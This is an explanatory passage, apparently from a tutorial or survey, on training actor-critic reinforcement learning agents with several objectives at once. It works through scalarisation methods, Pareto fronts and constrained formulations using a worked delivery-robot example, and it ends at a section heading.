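# Training Actor-Critic Agents on Several Preferences at Once

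## Actor-critic learning and what changes with several objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses those predictions to identify which of the actor's choices turned out better than usual.

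Textbook versions of these methods assume a single reward, but many tasks have several. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that may need speed in one setting and low energy use in another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. When such aims conflict, no single behaviour is best on all of them, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

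### One objective, one step

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the discounted total of the rewards from some step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The difference between them is the advantage:

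A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

In modern systems the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return rises fastest. Training estimates it from samples, as the average of

∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)

The first factor is the direction that makes action a more probable. The advantage sets the size of the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. The oldest methods multiply by the raw return instead, which makes every action in an easy stretch of the task look good. Subtracting a learned estimate of the state's value removes that effect. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the subtraction leaves the gradient estimate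 correct on average and makes it much less noisy. The policy is called the actor, and the learned value estimate is called the critic.

For example, a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, with discount factor γ = 0.9. It is at the start of an empty corridor, and its policy gives probability 0.5 each to accelerating and keeping its current speed. One actor-critic step then runs as follows.

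1. Act. The robot draws an action from its policy, and the draw is "accelerate". It receives a reward of 1.0 and reaches a new state.
2. Score. The critic's value was 6.0 for the old state and is 6.5 for the new one. The reward plus the discounted new value is 1.0 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85. That is 0.85 more than the critic predicted, so the estimated advantage is 0.85.
3. Update the critic. A gradient step on the squared error moves the old state's value from 6.0 some way towards 6.85.
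4. Update the actor. A gradient step weighted by 0.85 raises the probability of accelerating in that state.

Real implementations run the policy for several steps before each update. They add up several actual rewards and use the critic's prediction for the rewards after that, so one reward directly affects the estimates for several earlier actions.

Three actor-critic algorithms recur in work on several objectives. A2C (advantage actor-critic) applies the update just described to data from several copies of the environment running in parallel. It is the synchronous version of A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far each update can move the policy. SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced, reuses stored experience from older policies and adds a bonus for acting as randomly as the task allows.

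PPO's limit needs a closer look, because many of the multi-objective methods modify it. Collecting experience is expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large changes. Their remedy starts from the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of the action taken. For each sampled action, PPO maximises

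min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval and ε is a small number such as 0.2. In the corridor, the advantage of accelerating is positive and its old probability is 0.5. The objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.6, where ρ reaches 1.2. Past that point the clipped term is flat and the sample contributes no further push. For an action with a negative advantage the push stops at 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way: if the probability of a good action has dropped to 0.35, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the gradient that would repair the mistake stays in force.

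Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, largely because training went very badly on one task. The method has since spread well beyond robots. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the same clipped objective and learned value function.

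### From one reward to a vector

If the robot also earns a reward for saving energy, the reward at each step becomes a vector with one number per objective. The rest of the decision process stays the same, and Hayes and colleagues call the result a multi-objective Markov decision process. The value, the action value and the advantage also become vectors with one number per objective.

The change breaks the last part of the actor-critic step, where the sign of the advantage determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. If accelerating in the corridor has an advantage of 0.85 on speed and −0.48 on energy, the right update depends on how much the user cares about each objective. With equal weights, the weighted advantage is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.185, so the probability of accelerating should rise. With a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on energy, the weighted advantage is about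 −0.21, so the probability should fall.

Whole policies run into the same difficulty. The return vector of a policy is the expected discounted total of each objective under that policy. Say the robot has three pure policies to choose from, with return vectors written as (speed, energy saving):

- Fast: (10, 1)
- Balanced: (7, 7)
- Frugal: (1, 10)

With a single reward, any two policies can be compared by their expected return. Here Fast beats Balanced on speed but loses to it on energy, so neither is better until someone decides how to weigh speed against energy.

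Some comparisons need no such decision. One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A clumsy policy with returns of (6, 5) would be dominated by Balanced, and nobody who likes both speed and energy saving would want it. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. Fast, Balanced and Frugal are all on it. (If the robot could toss a coin before each delivery to choose between two policies, the average results would fill in the straight lines between the points. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in finite problems the achievable return vectors form a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. The example keeps to the three pure policies.)

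The user can pick one point from the front by supplying a weighting, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. With two objectives, a single number is enough. If speed has weight w, energy saving has weight 1 − w, and each policy's weighted return is a straight line when plotted against w.

| Policy | Weighted return | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
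| Fast | 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Frugal | 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Frugal beats Balanced when 10 − 9w > 7, which means w < 1/3. Fast beats Balanced when 1 + 9w > 7, which means w > 2/3. So Frugal is best below 1/3, Balanced between 1/3 and 2/3, and Fast above 2/3, with ties at the two boundaries. A weighted sum is only one way to express a trade-off, and on fronts with other shapes it can miss points a user might want.

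### Three aims that go by confusing names

What should training deliver? That depends on when the weighting becomes known and whether it will change.

If the user knows the weights in advance and they stay fixed, one policy is enough. Weighting the rewards at each step and then summing over steps gives the same total as summing each objective's rewards first and then weighting the sums. The vector problem therefore reduces to a single-objective problem with reward w · r, which A2C, PPO or SAC can solve without modification.

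However, the user must choose the weights before seeing what behaviour they produce. Hayes and colleagues write that, in practice, engineers guess at a combined reward, train, look at the behaviour and guess again. They add that this leaves engineers making trade-offs that the people affected should make, such as a government in the case of the reservoir. Outcomes also do not change in proportion to the weights. Moving the robot's w from 0.35 to 0.65 changes nothing, since Balanced is best throughout, but moving it from 0.65 to 0.70 raises the speed return from 7 to 10 and cuts energy saving from 7 to 1.

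A second aim is to find a set of policies that covers the useful trade-offs, so that the user can choose one after seeing their return vectors. The simplest method is to repeat single-weighting training for many weightings, but this can waste many runs. On the robot, thirty runs with w spread evenly from 0 to 1 would find at most three distinct policies. Hayes and colleagues had a similar result when they trained 30 policies for a simulated dam that had to balance flood risk against water demand. They sampled weightings across the whole range, but the great majority of the policies ended up close to the same trade-off.

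The third aim, and the main concern here, is a single policy for all weightings. A conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), takes both the state and the weighting as input, so the user can change the robot's behaviour by changing a number, without retraining. For the delivery robot, one network would have to act like Frugal at w = 0.2 and like Fast at w = 0.8. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026), the actor and the critic both take the weighting as input, because the value of a state depends on how the robot will behave afterwards.

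The main reason to share one network across weightings is that good policies for similar weightings often have much in common. A robot that prioritizes speed and one that saves energy both have to steer around people and find the door. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that training them separately means learning those skills twice. Experiments have to establish whether one network can match a collection of networks that each specialize in one weighting.

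Papers use conflicting labels for these aims. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call conditioned policies "single-policy" methods because there is one network. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining such agents, reserves "single-policy" for one fixed compromise and calls conditioned policies "multi-policy". Both usages make sense, but a reader who applies one paper's definition to the other will misclassify conditioned policies.

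### Hypervolume and expected utility

When two training methods optimize a single objective, the one that reaches the higher return is better. But with several objectives, each method produces a set of return vectors, so comparing methods requires summarizing each set as a number. Most papers report one or both of the following measures.

Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that the collection dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), the robot's Fast policy dominates a 10 × 1 rectangle, Balanced a 7 × 7 rectangle and Frugal a 1 × 10 rectangle. These rectangles overlap, and each overlap is counted only once. Balanced contributes 49, Frugal adds the 1 × 3 area above Balanced's rectangle, and Fast adds the 3 × 1 area to the right of it. The hypervolume is therefore 49 + 3 + 3 = 55.

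With many objectives, the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the result by sampling. Huang and colleagues, who work with five objectives scaled to run from 0 to 1, draw 200,000 random points and calculate the share that at least one return vector dominates. The same procedure on the robot's 10 × 10 square would give a share of about 55%.

Expected utility starts from the user instead. It asks what weighted return a user would get on average if the weighting came from some stated distribution. In the version that Hayes and colleagues give, the user always receives the best policy in the set for the weighting in question:

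expected utility = average over w of the highest weighted return in the set

If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected utility is the average of the best weighted return over that range. The best weighted return falls linearly from 10 to 7 in the lowest third, stays at 7 in the middle third, and rises linearly back to 10 in the top third. The thirds average 8.5, 7 and 8.5, so the expected utility is 8.0. Without Balanced, expected utility would drop to 7.75 and hypervolume to 19.

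Huang and colleagues, like Bonin and colleagues, use a second version for conditioned policies. It averages the weighted return that the policy earns at each weighting, without searching for the best policy in the set. Suppose a conditioned robot has learned all three behaviours but switches between them at w = 1/4 and w = 3/4, when it should switch at 1/3 and 2/3. The first version still gives 8.0, since all three return vectors are in the set, but the second gives about 7.94. The two versions give the same value only if the policy uses the best of its learned behaviours at every weighting.

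## Writing a trade-off as a formula

A scalarisation is a formula that turns a return vector into one number that an agent with several objectives can maximise. The weighted sum is the simplest and most common scalarisation. Its main drawback is that users may not be able to get the trade-off they want by adjusting the weights. In the earlier delivery-robot example, as the weight on speed passes 2/3, the best policy switches from Balanced, which returns (7, 7) on speed and energy saving, straight to Fast, which returns (10, 1). No weight gives a user something in between.

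### What a weighted sum can reach

Behaviour between Fast and Balanced is possible. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each delivery and runs Fast on heads and Balanced on tails. Its average return is (8.5, 4), and no other policy or mixture dominates that, so the mixture is Pareto-optimal. At w = 2/3 its weighted return is 2/3 × 8.5 + 1/3 × 4 = 7, the same as for Fast and for Balanced. At any higher weight Fast has a higher weighted return than the mixture, and at any lower weight one of the other policies does, so no weight makes the mixture the only best choice.

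Every finite problem has this feature, for a geometric reason. A policy's occupancy measure lists the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The return on an objective is the sum of each share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ, so returns are a linear function of the shares. The shares only have to be non-negative and make the flow into each state match the flow out. These are finitely many linear conditions, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners. A linear function maps one polytope onto another, so the achievable returns also form a polytope, as Li and colleagues describe for discounted tasks. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for tasks of fixed length. The agent can also do without the coin toss, because a policy that chooses each action in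 proportion to its share in the mixture's occupancy measure gets the same average returns by randomising at every step.

On such a shape, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it last touches the achievable region. It nearly always touches at a corner, and the corners are deterministic policies. It touches a whole edge only when it is parallel to that edge, and then every point on the edge has the same weighted sum. A grid of weights will rarely include the exact weights that produce this tie, and even if it does, the solver can return any of the tied points.

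According to Qiu and colleagues, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) showed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise. Qiu and colleagues give the more precise result that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. But a policy that only ever ties for the maximum is hard to select by choosing weights. In their example, an agent has two actions, worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two is Pareto-optimal, but all mixtures tie at equal weights, and any other weighting selects one of the two actions alone.

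With two objectives, one could find the corners and join neighbouring ones with straight lines. With three or more, it is harder to tell which corners share an edge or a face. Li and colleagues show that, for all but a negligible set of problems, the policies at adjacent corners differ in the action they take in a single state. Their algorithm solves one ordinary reinforcement learning problem to find a first corner, then moves along the front by testing policies that differ by one action. It needs a fully known, finite problem, so it is a planning method and cannot replace training a network.

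The effect of a weight also depends on the units. If the robot's designers measured energy saving in units ten times smaller, Fast, Balanced and Frugal would return (10, 10), (7, 70) and (1, 100). A weight of 0.8 on speed would then select Frugal, the slowest of the three.

Some users cannot accept randomised behaviour. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, give safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to insist on deterministic policies. This requirement rules out the mixtures that filled in the edges. Suppose the robot has a fourth pure policy, Brisk, with returns of (8, 4). None of the other three dominates it. Its weighted return is 4 + 4w, which beats Balanced only if w > 3/4 and beats Fast only if w < 3/5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum selects Brisk, even though a user might well prefer it.

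Papers often state this failure too broadly. For example, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) motivates its method by the concave stretches of the front that weighted sums cannot reach. In a finite problem with randomised policies and average returns, the front has no concave stretches. The limitation applies to deterministic policies, and it can apply to a neural network that cannot represent all mixtures of policies.

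### The largest gap to an ideal point

The weighted Chebyshev formula (many papers write "Tchebycheff") starts from an ideal point I, which lists the best value of each objective taken separately. No policy has to achieve it. The formula scores a return vector J by its largest weighted shortfall, and the agent minimises that:

minimise over policies: max over objectives k of wₖ(Iₖ − Jₖ)

The robot's ideal point is (10, 10), which combines the speed of Fast with the energy saving of Frugal. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on energy saving, the candidates compare as follows.

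| Policy | Returns | Weighted sum | Weighted speed gap | Weighted energy gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 1) | 8.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Half Fast, half Balanced | (8.5, 4) | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | (7, 7) | 7.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Frugal | (1, 10) | 2.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

The weighted sum selects Fast, while the Chebyshev formula selects the half-and-half mixture. At that mixture the two weighted gaps are equal, so a shift towards either Fast or Balanced would widen one of them. With the Chebyshev formula, small changes in the weights change the solution only slightly. When w goes from 0.65 to 0.70, the Chebyshev solution moves from about (7.7, 5.7) to (7.9, 5.2), while the weighted sum jumps from Balanced to Fast. The Chebyshev formula also works without mixtures. Among the four pure policies, it selects Brisk at weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

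One drawback is that the answer now depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. With the ideal point at (12, 12), the weights 0.8 and 0.2 select (9.5, 2) instead of (8.5, 4). The formula can also fail to separate a good policy from a wasteful one. Suppose the robot's only options were Balanced and a variant that returns (7, 6). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both have a largest gap of 2.4, because speed determines the score and the lost unit of energy saving doesn't change it. The variant is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on every objective. Röpke and colleagues use an augmented Chebyshev function, which adds a small weighted-sum term to break such ties.

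To train an agent with this formula, Qiu and colleagues use the fact that the largest of several numbers equals their highest possible weighted average. They can therefore minimise the largest gap by shifting a second set of weights towards whichever objective is furthest behind and improving the policy on the resulting weighted sum. For finite problems with randomised policies, they prove that on the order of 1/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best Chebyshev score, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a second version, the agent explores the environment once, before receiving any weighting, and can then compute a policy for each new weighting from the stored data.

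Although the Chebyshev formula can describe every point on a front, a simple learner that uses it may not find and keep them all. *Deep Sea Treasure* is a small grid game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, and one version has a concave front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares three learners on that version: Q-learning with a weighted sum, Q-learning with the Chebyshev formula, and Pareto Q-learning, which stores a whole set of undominated returns. All three reached similar hypervolumes. Pareto Q-learning converged after 60,000 steps and missed only one solution. The other two kept learning until about 150,000 steps, and both lost solutions they had already found.

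Part of the difficulty is that Q-learning builds a long-term value by adding up rewards step by step, and a maximum over gaps doesn't add up that way. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem because they use only the change in the final score as the policy changes. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) build the weighted Chebyshev formula into an actor-critic method and bound the amount of data it needs. Their guarantee is for Pareto stationarity, a weaker property than Pareto optimality, which means that no small change to the policy's parameters improves every objective.

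### Fairness and the worst objective

If the objectives stand for people or groups, a user may care most about whichever one does worst. The max-min formula says so directly:

maximise over policies: min over objectives k of Jₖ

For the robot, the formula selects Balanced, whose lower return is 7. The formula is a special case of Chebyshev because, when all objectives have equal weights and the same ideal value, the smallest return is the furthest from the ideal.

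Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find the max-min value with weighted sums. Their method considers the best achievable weighted return for each weighting, then finds the weighting at which this return is lowest. For the robot, the lowest value is the 7 that Balanced earns in the middle third, which is also the max-min value. The best weighted return is always a convex function of the weights, so a learner can find its minimum by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers it.

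Finding the right weights still doesn't give the right policy. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The search correctly ends at equal weights, but at those weights the first two actions tie for best. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes one of them gets a return of (30, 0) or (0, 30), so its worst objective scores 0. Taking each of the two actions half the time gives (15, 15).

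The proposed remedy is to add an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly, so that the agent chooses evenly between tied actions. The bonus also makes the agent sometimes take the bad third action, about 23% of the time with a bonus strength of 1 and about 0.3% with a strength of 0.1.

Max-min considers only the worst objective. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) use a gentler form of fairness based on concave welfare functions, which give a gain more weight when the objective that receives it is doing badly. They learn a set of fair policies for users with different preferences, whereas earlier methods learned one fair policy for fixed preferences.

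### A smooth formula with one target per weighting

A conditioned policy has to learn what to do at every weighting, so it helps if each weighting has exactly one right answer and nearby weightings have nearby answers. The weighted sum has neither property. The plain Chebyshev formula can leave ties, and it is awkward for gradient methods because, as Murillo-González and colleagues explain, its gradient follows only the objective that is currently worst and jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst.

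Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version, which other researchers had developed for general optimisation problems:

u(J, w) = −τ log Σₖ exp( wₖ(Iₖ − Jₖ) / τ )

The agent maximises u. The number τ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing, and the formula approaches the plain Chebyshev one as τ shrinks towards 0. For larger τ, every objective affects the score, and those with the largest weighted gaps affect it most.

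They prove three facts about finite problems with randomised policies.

The target is unique. Maximising u is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm. If all weights are positive, that sum curves strictly upwards in every direction, so it has only one lowest point on a convex set. The target is also Pareto-optimal, since u rises whenever any objective improves.

Every Pareto-optimal return vector is the target of some weighting w. This is because each Pareto-optimal point on a polytope maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights, and we can always choose w so that the gradient of u at that point points in the same direction as the vector of those weights.

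Finally, the target moves continuously with the weighting, provided that no weight falls below a fixed minimum δ. This rules out jumps but hardly limits how quickly the target can move, because the constant that bounds its speed in the proof grows very fast as τ or δ shrinks. For the robot with τ = 1, an ideal point of (11, 11) and δ = 0.1, the constant is about 22 million, while the actual target moves by a few tens of units of return per unit of w.

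The smoothing parameter also shifts the targets. With the ideal point back at (10, 10) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, plain Chebyshev selects (8.5, 4). Smoothing with τ = 0.1 gives (8.56, 3.88), and τ = 1 gives (9.08, 2.84). From about τ = 2.6 upwards the target is Fast, as it is for the weighted sum. Murillo-González and colleagues describe a dilemma in which more smoothing causes this drift, but with very little smoothing only the worst objective contributes to the gradient. Their PPO-based method reduces τ as learning proceeds and raises it again when the gradients of different objectives start to conflict. They train for one chosen trade-off at a time and do not aim to learn the whole front.

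### Re-deriving the weights at each step

Kubo and colleagues find the target by turning the nonlinear problem into a series of weighted sums. One round of their algorithm, concave mirror descent policy iteration, works as follows.

1. Compute the return vector J of the current policy.
2. Take the gradient of u at J. It has one positive number per objective, and these numbers serve as temporary linear weights.
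3. Combine the reward vector into a single reward with the temporary weights.
4. Improve the policy on that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. In a finite problem the result has a closed form: the new probability of each action is proportional to its old probability times exp(Q/α), where α sets the strength of the penalty.

For the robot with w = 0.8 and τ = 1, if the current policy is Fast, the speed gap is zero and the energy gap is large. The temporary weights (rescaled to sum to one) are then 0.40 for speed and 0.60 for energy, which favour Balanced. If the current policy is Balanced, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04, which favour Fast. An agent that solved each weighted problem completely would alternate between the two policies forever. The penalty in the fourth step prevents this by keeping each policy change small, and the policy settles at the mixture with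 returns of (9.08, 2.84). There the temporary weights are exactly 2/3 and 1/3, and every policy on the edge between Fast and Balanced has the same weighted return, so the linear reward no longer pushes the policy towards either one.

After k rounds, the utility falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant divided by k. If the starting policy varies continuously with the weighting, so does the policy after any finite number of rounds. Continuity is the property that matters for a conditioned policy, which has to represent all these policies in one network.

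CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps the user's linear weights and adds an entropy bonus, which breaks ties and smooths the jumps. According to Kubo and colleagues, CAPQL corresponds to their own update with a linear utility and with the penalty measured from a uniformly random policy instead of the current one. CAPQL therefore always pulls the policy towards randomness, which the moving reference policy avoids.

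The resulting bias is easy to see when the robot makes a single choice among Fast, Balanced and Frugal. At w = 2/3 with a bonus strength of 3, it chooses Frugal about 16% of the time and averages 7.33 on speed and 4.93 on energy saving. A mixture of Fast and Balanced with the same speed would score 6.33 on energy saving. A much weaker bonus removes most of this loss, but then the choice again switches abruptly near w = 2/3.

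Kubo and colleagues tested this on a known problem with four states and two actions, using 100 weightings for each method. The weighted sum found only the corners of the front. CAPQL found points between them, but across three bonus strengths it either covered the front densely or matched it accurately, never both. Their algorithm did both at all three settings of τ. They could compute every return exactly, so learning errors did not affect the comparison of the formulas, but the test covered only one small problem.

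The proofs require strictly positive weights. With weights of 1 and 0, the formula gives Fast the same score as a version that wastes more energy at the same speed. The proofs also do not carry over to neural networks, and Kubo and colleagues offer no theory for that case. Their deep actor-critic version does well on benchmarks, but it differs from the tabular algorithm in other ways too, such as estimating the ideal point from high percentiles of the rewards seen so far. The ideal point affects which trade-off a weighting selects, as the (12, 12) example showed.

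The deep version also takes the gradient of u at the critic's prediction for the current state and action, whereas the theory uses the whole policy's return from the start, and the two can differ a lot. In a state where the critic predicts a remaining return of only (2, 2), both gaps are 8, and the temporary weight on speed exceeds 0.99 for the user who asked for 0.8. The actor would then favour speed almost exclusively in that state, regardless of the balance over the whole delivery.

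### Averages over many runs, or each run separately

The half-and-half mixture returns (8.5, 4) on average, but no single delivery ever does. Each one returns (10, 1) or (7, 7). With a weighted sum this makes no difference, because the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. With any nonlinear formula, the order matters:

- Utility of the expected return: average the return vectors over runs, then apply the formula. Papers call this SER, for scalarised expected returns.
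- Expected utility of each run: apply the formula to each run, then average the results. Papers call this ESR, for expected scalarised returns.

Suppose the robot can either toss a coin to choose between Fast, which returns (10, 1), and Frugal, which returns (1, 10), or run a steady policy that always returns (5, 5). The user's utility is the lower of the two numbers. The coin toss has an expected return of (5.5, 5.5), so the utility of its expected return is 5.5, higher than the steady policy's 5. But every run of the coin toss has a utility of 1, so its expected utility is only 1, while the steady policy's is still 5.

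The right order depends on the user. A courier company with thousands of deliveries a day mostly cares about averages, while a patient who goes through a treatment once cares about how that one run balances benefit and side effects. The Chebyshev, max-min and smooth Chebyshev results above are all about the utility of the expected return. They lose much of their appeal under the other order, which judges each run separately. Tossing a coin between two policies before a run can then never beat the better of the two. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Fast has a largest gap of 1.8 and Balanced 2.4, so a coin toss between them averages 2.1, which is worse than Fast alone.

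The expected utility of each run is also harder to optimise, because the right action depends on what the agent has already collected as well as on its current state. For example, if two robots are at the same spot, one that has been fast but wasteful should now save energy, while one that has been slow but thrifty should hurry. A Bellman equation links a state's value to the values of the states that follow. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) derives one that also tracks time and accumulated reward, and uses it to compute approximately optimal policies that change over the course of a run. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines Pareto optimality for whole distributions of returns. It is aimed at applications such as autonomous driving, where two policies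 with the same average returns can carry very different risks.

### Bias from estimated returns

Kubo and colleagues' tabular algorithm computes J exactly, but in most applications the agent has to estimate J from a limited number of runs. A nonlinear utility then turns random errors in the estimate into a systematic error in the gradient.

Suppose the utility is the logarithm of the speed return plus the logarithm of the energy return, a common fairness formula. The temporary weight on speed is then 1 divided by the speed return. If the true return is 5, the weight should be 0.2. Now suppose the estimated return is 4 or 6 with equal probability, so it is correct on average. The weight is then 1/4 or 1/6, which averages about 0.208, so the actor gives speed about 4% too much weight on average. Repeating the update many times doesn't remove this error, because the weight is still too high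 on average. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem because its weights are constants.

Larger batches reduce the bias. With four times as many runs, the typical error halves, and estimates of 4.5 and 5.5 give an average weight of 0.202, a bias of 1%. In *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) prove how fast the bias shrinks for concave utilities in general. If the utility's gradient changes at a bounded rate, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B for a batch of B runs. If that rate of change is also smooth, as with the logarithm away from zero, the bias shrinks like 1/B.

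In the less smooth case, keeping the bias below ε takes about 1/ε² runs per update. Earlier guarantees for policy-gradient methods therefore required on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples in total, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary reinforcement learning. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

Ganesh and Aggarwal get back to 1/ε² using multi-level Monte Carlo. The agent starts from the gradient weights computed with a single run. It then draws a random level q, with probability 1/2 for level 1, 1/4 for level 2 and so on, and collects 2^q runs. It computes the weights from all of these runs and again from the first half of them, multiplies the difference by 2^q and adds the result to the starting weights. Above a maximum batch size, it skips this correction. On average, the corrections from neighbouring levels cancel, leaving the estimate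 from the largest batch. With a maximum of 1,024 runs, the bias is that of a 1,024-run batch, but the agent collects only about 10 runs per update on average. Each update is noisier, but this slows learning much less than a constant bias would.

The technique is unnecessary for the smoother utilities, because a plain natural policy gradient needs only about 1/ε² samples for them. This method rescales each step according to how strongly the step changes the action probabilities.

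These theorems don't cover the plain Chebyshev and max-min formulas, whose gradients jump. They do cover the smooth Chebyshev formula, but its gradient changes faster as τ shrinks, so approximating the plain formula more closely increases the bias for a given batch size. The results also assume one fixed utility, a policy class rich enough to come close to the optimum, and returns estimated from complete sampled runs. Actor-critic methods usually estimate returns with a learned critic instead, whose errors need not average out to zero, and multi-level sampling doesn't correct those errors. Theory for approximate values is starting to appear. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) moves from finite tables to linear models, which are still much simpler than the neural networks in deep actor-critic agents.

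## Preferences as limits with learned multipliers

The delivery robot's operator may have no idea how to weigh speed against energy saving, but may know that the battery budget requires an average energy saving of at least 4. The operator can then skip the weights and ask for the fastest policy within that limit:

maximise over policies: J_speed, subject to J_energy ≥ 4

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It can have any number of limits, and each can set a minimum for something desirable or a maximum for something harmful. The robot's solution is an equal mixture of Fast and Balanced, which returns (8.5, 4). The limit makes this mixture the only best choice, which no weighting can do.

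### From a limit to a weighting

The usual way to handle a limit is to turn it into a penalty. The Lagrangian adds the margin by which a policy meets the limit, times a number λ ≥ 0 called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_speed + λ(J_energy − 4)

Fast scores 10 − 3λ, Balanced 7 + 3λ and Frugal 1 + 6λ. The half-and-half mixture meets the limit exactly, so it scores 8.5 for every λ, and the best score is never lower than that. At λ = 0.5, Fast and Balanced also score 8.5 and nothing scores more. λ = 0.5 therefore minimises the best score, and this minimum equals the best speed within the limit. This equality, known as strong duality, holds in finite problems with randomised policies if some policy meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition).

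A multiplier λ is equivalent to a weighting. Speed has weight 1 and energy saving has weight λ, and dividing both by 1 + λ makes them sum to one. For λ = 0.5, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the weighting at which Fast and Balanced tie.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Between Fast and Balanced, each extra unit of energy saving reduces speed by half a unit, so the multiplier is 0.5 for every limit between 1 and 7. With a limit of 5, for example, the best returns are (8, 5). The learner therefore can't determine which mixture to use from the multiplier alone.

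Limits do remove the problem with units. If the designers measure energy saving in units ten times smaller, the limit becomes 40, the multiplier becomes 0.05 and the best policy stays the same. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three mazes that differ only in their rewards. Reaching the goal earns 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the maze, and crossing certain bridges carries a penalty of up to half that. A policy that maximises the average return takes the bridge that suits the third maze, because its rewards are the largest, and does badly in the other two. With minimum returns of 5, 50 and 500, the best policy takes a different bridge that is acceptable in all three.

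If the operator insists on a deterministic policy, multipliers can miss the best one, just as weighted sums can. The best deterministic policy within the limit is Brisk, with returns of (8, 4), and no multiplier selects it.

### Two updates

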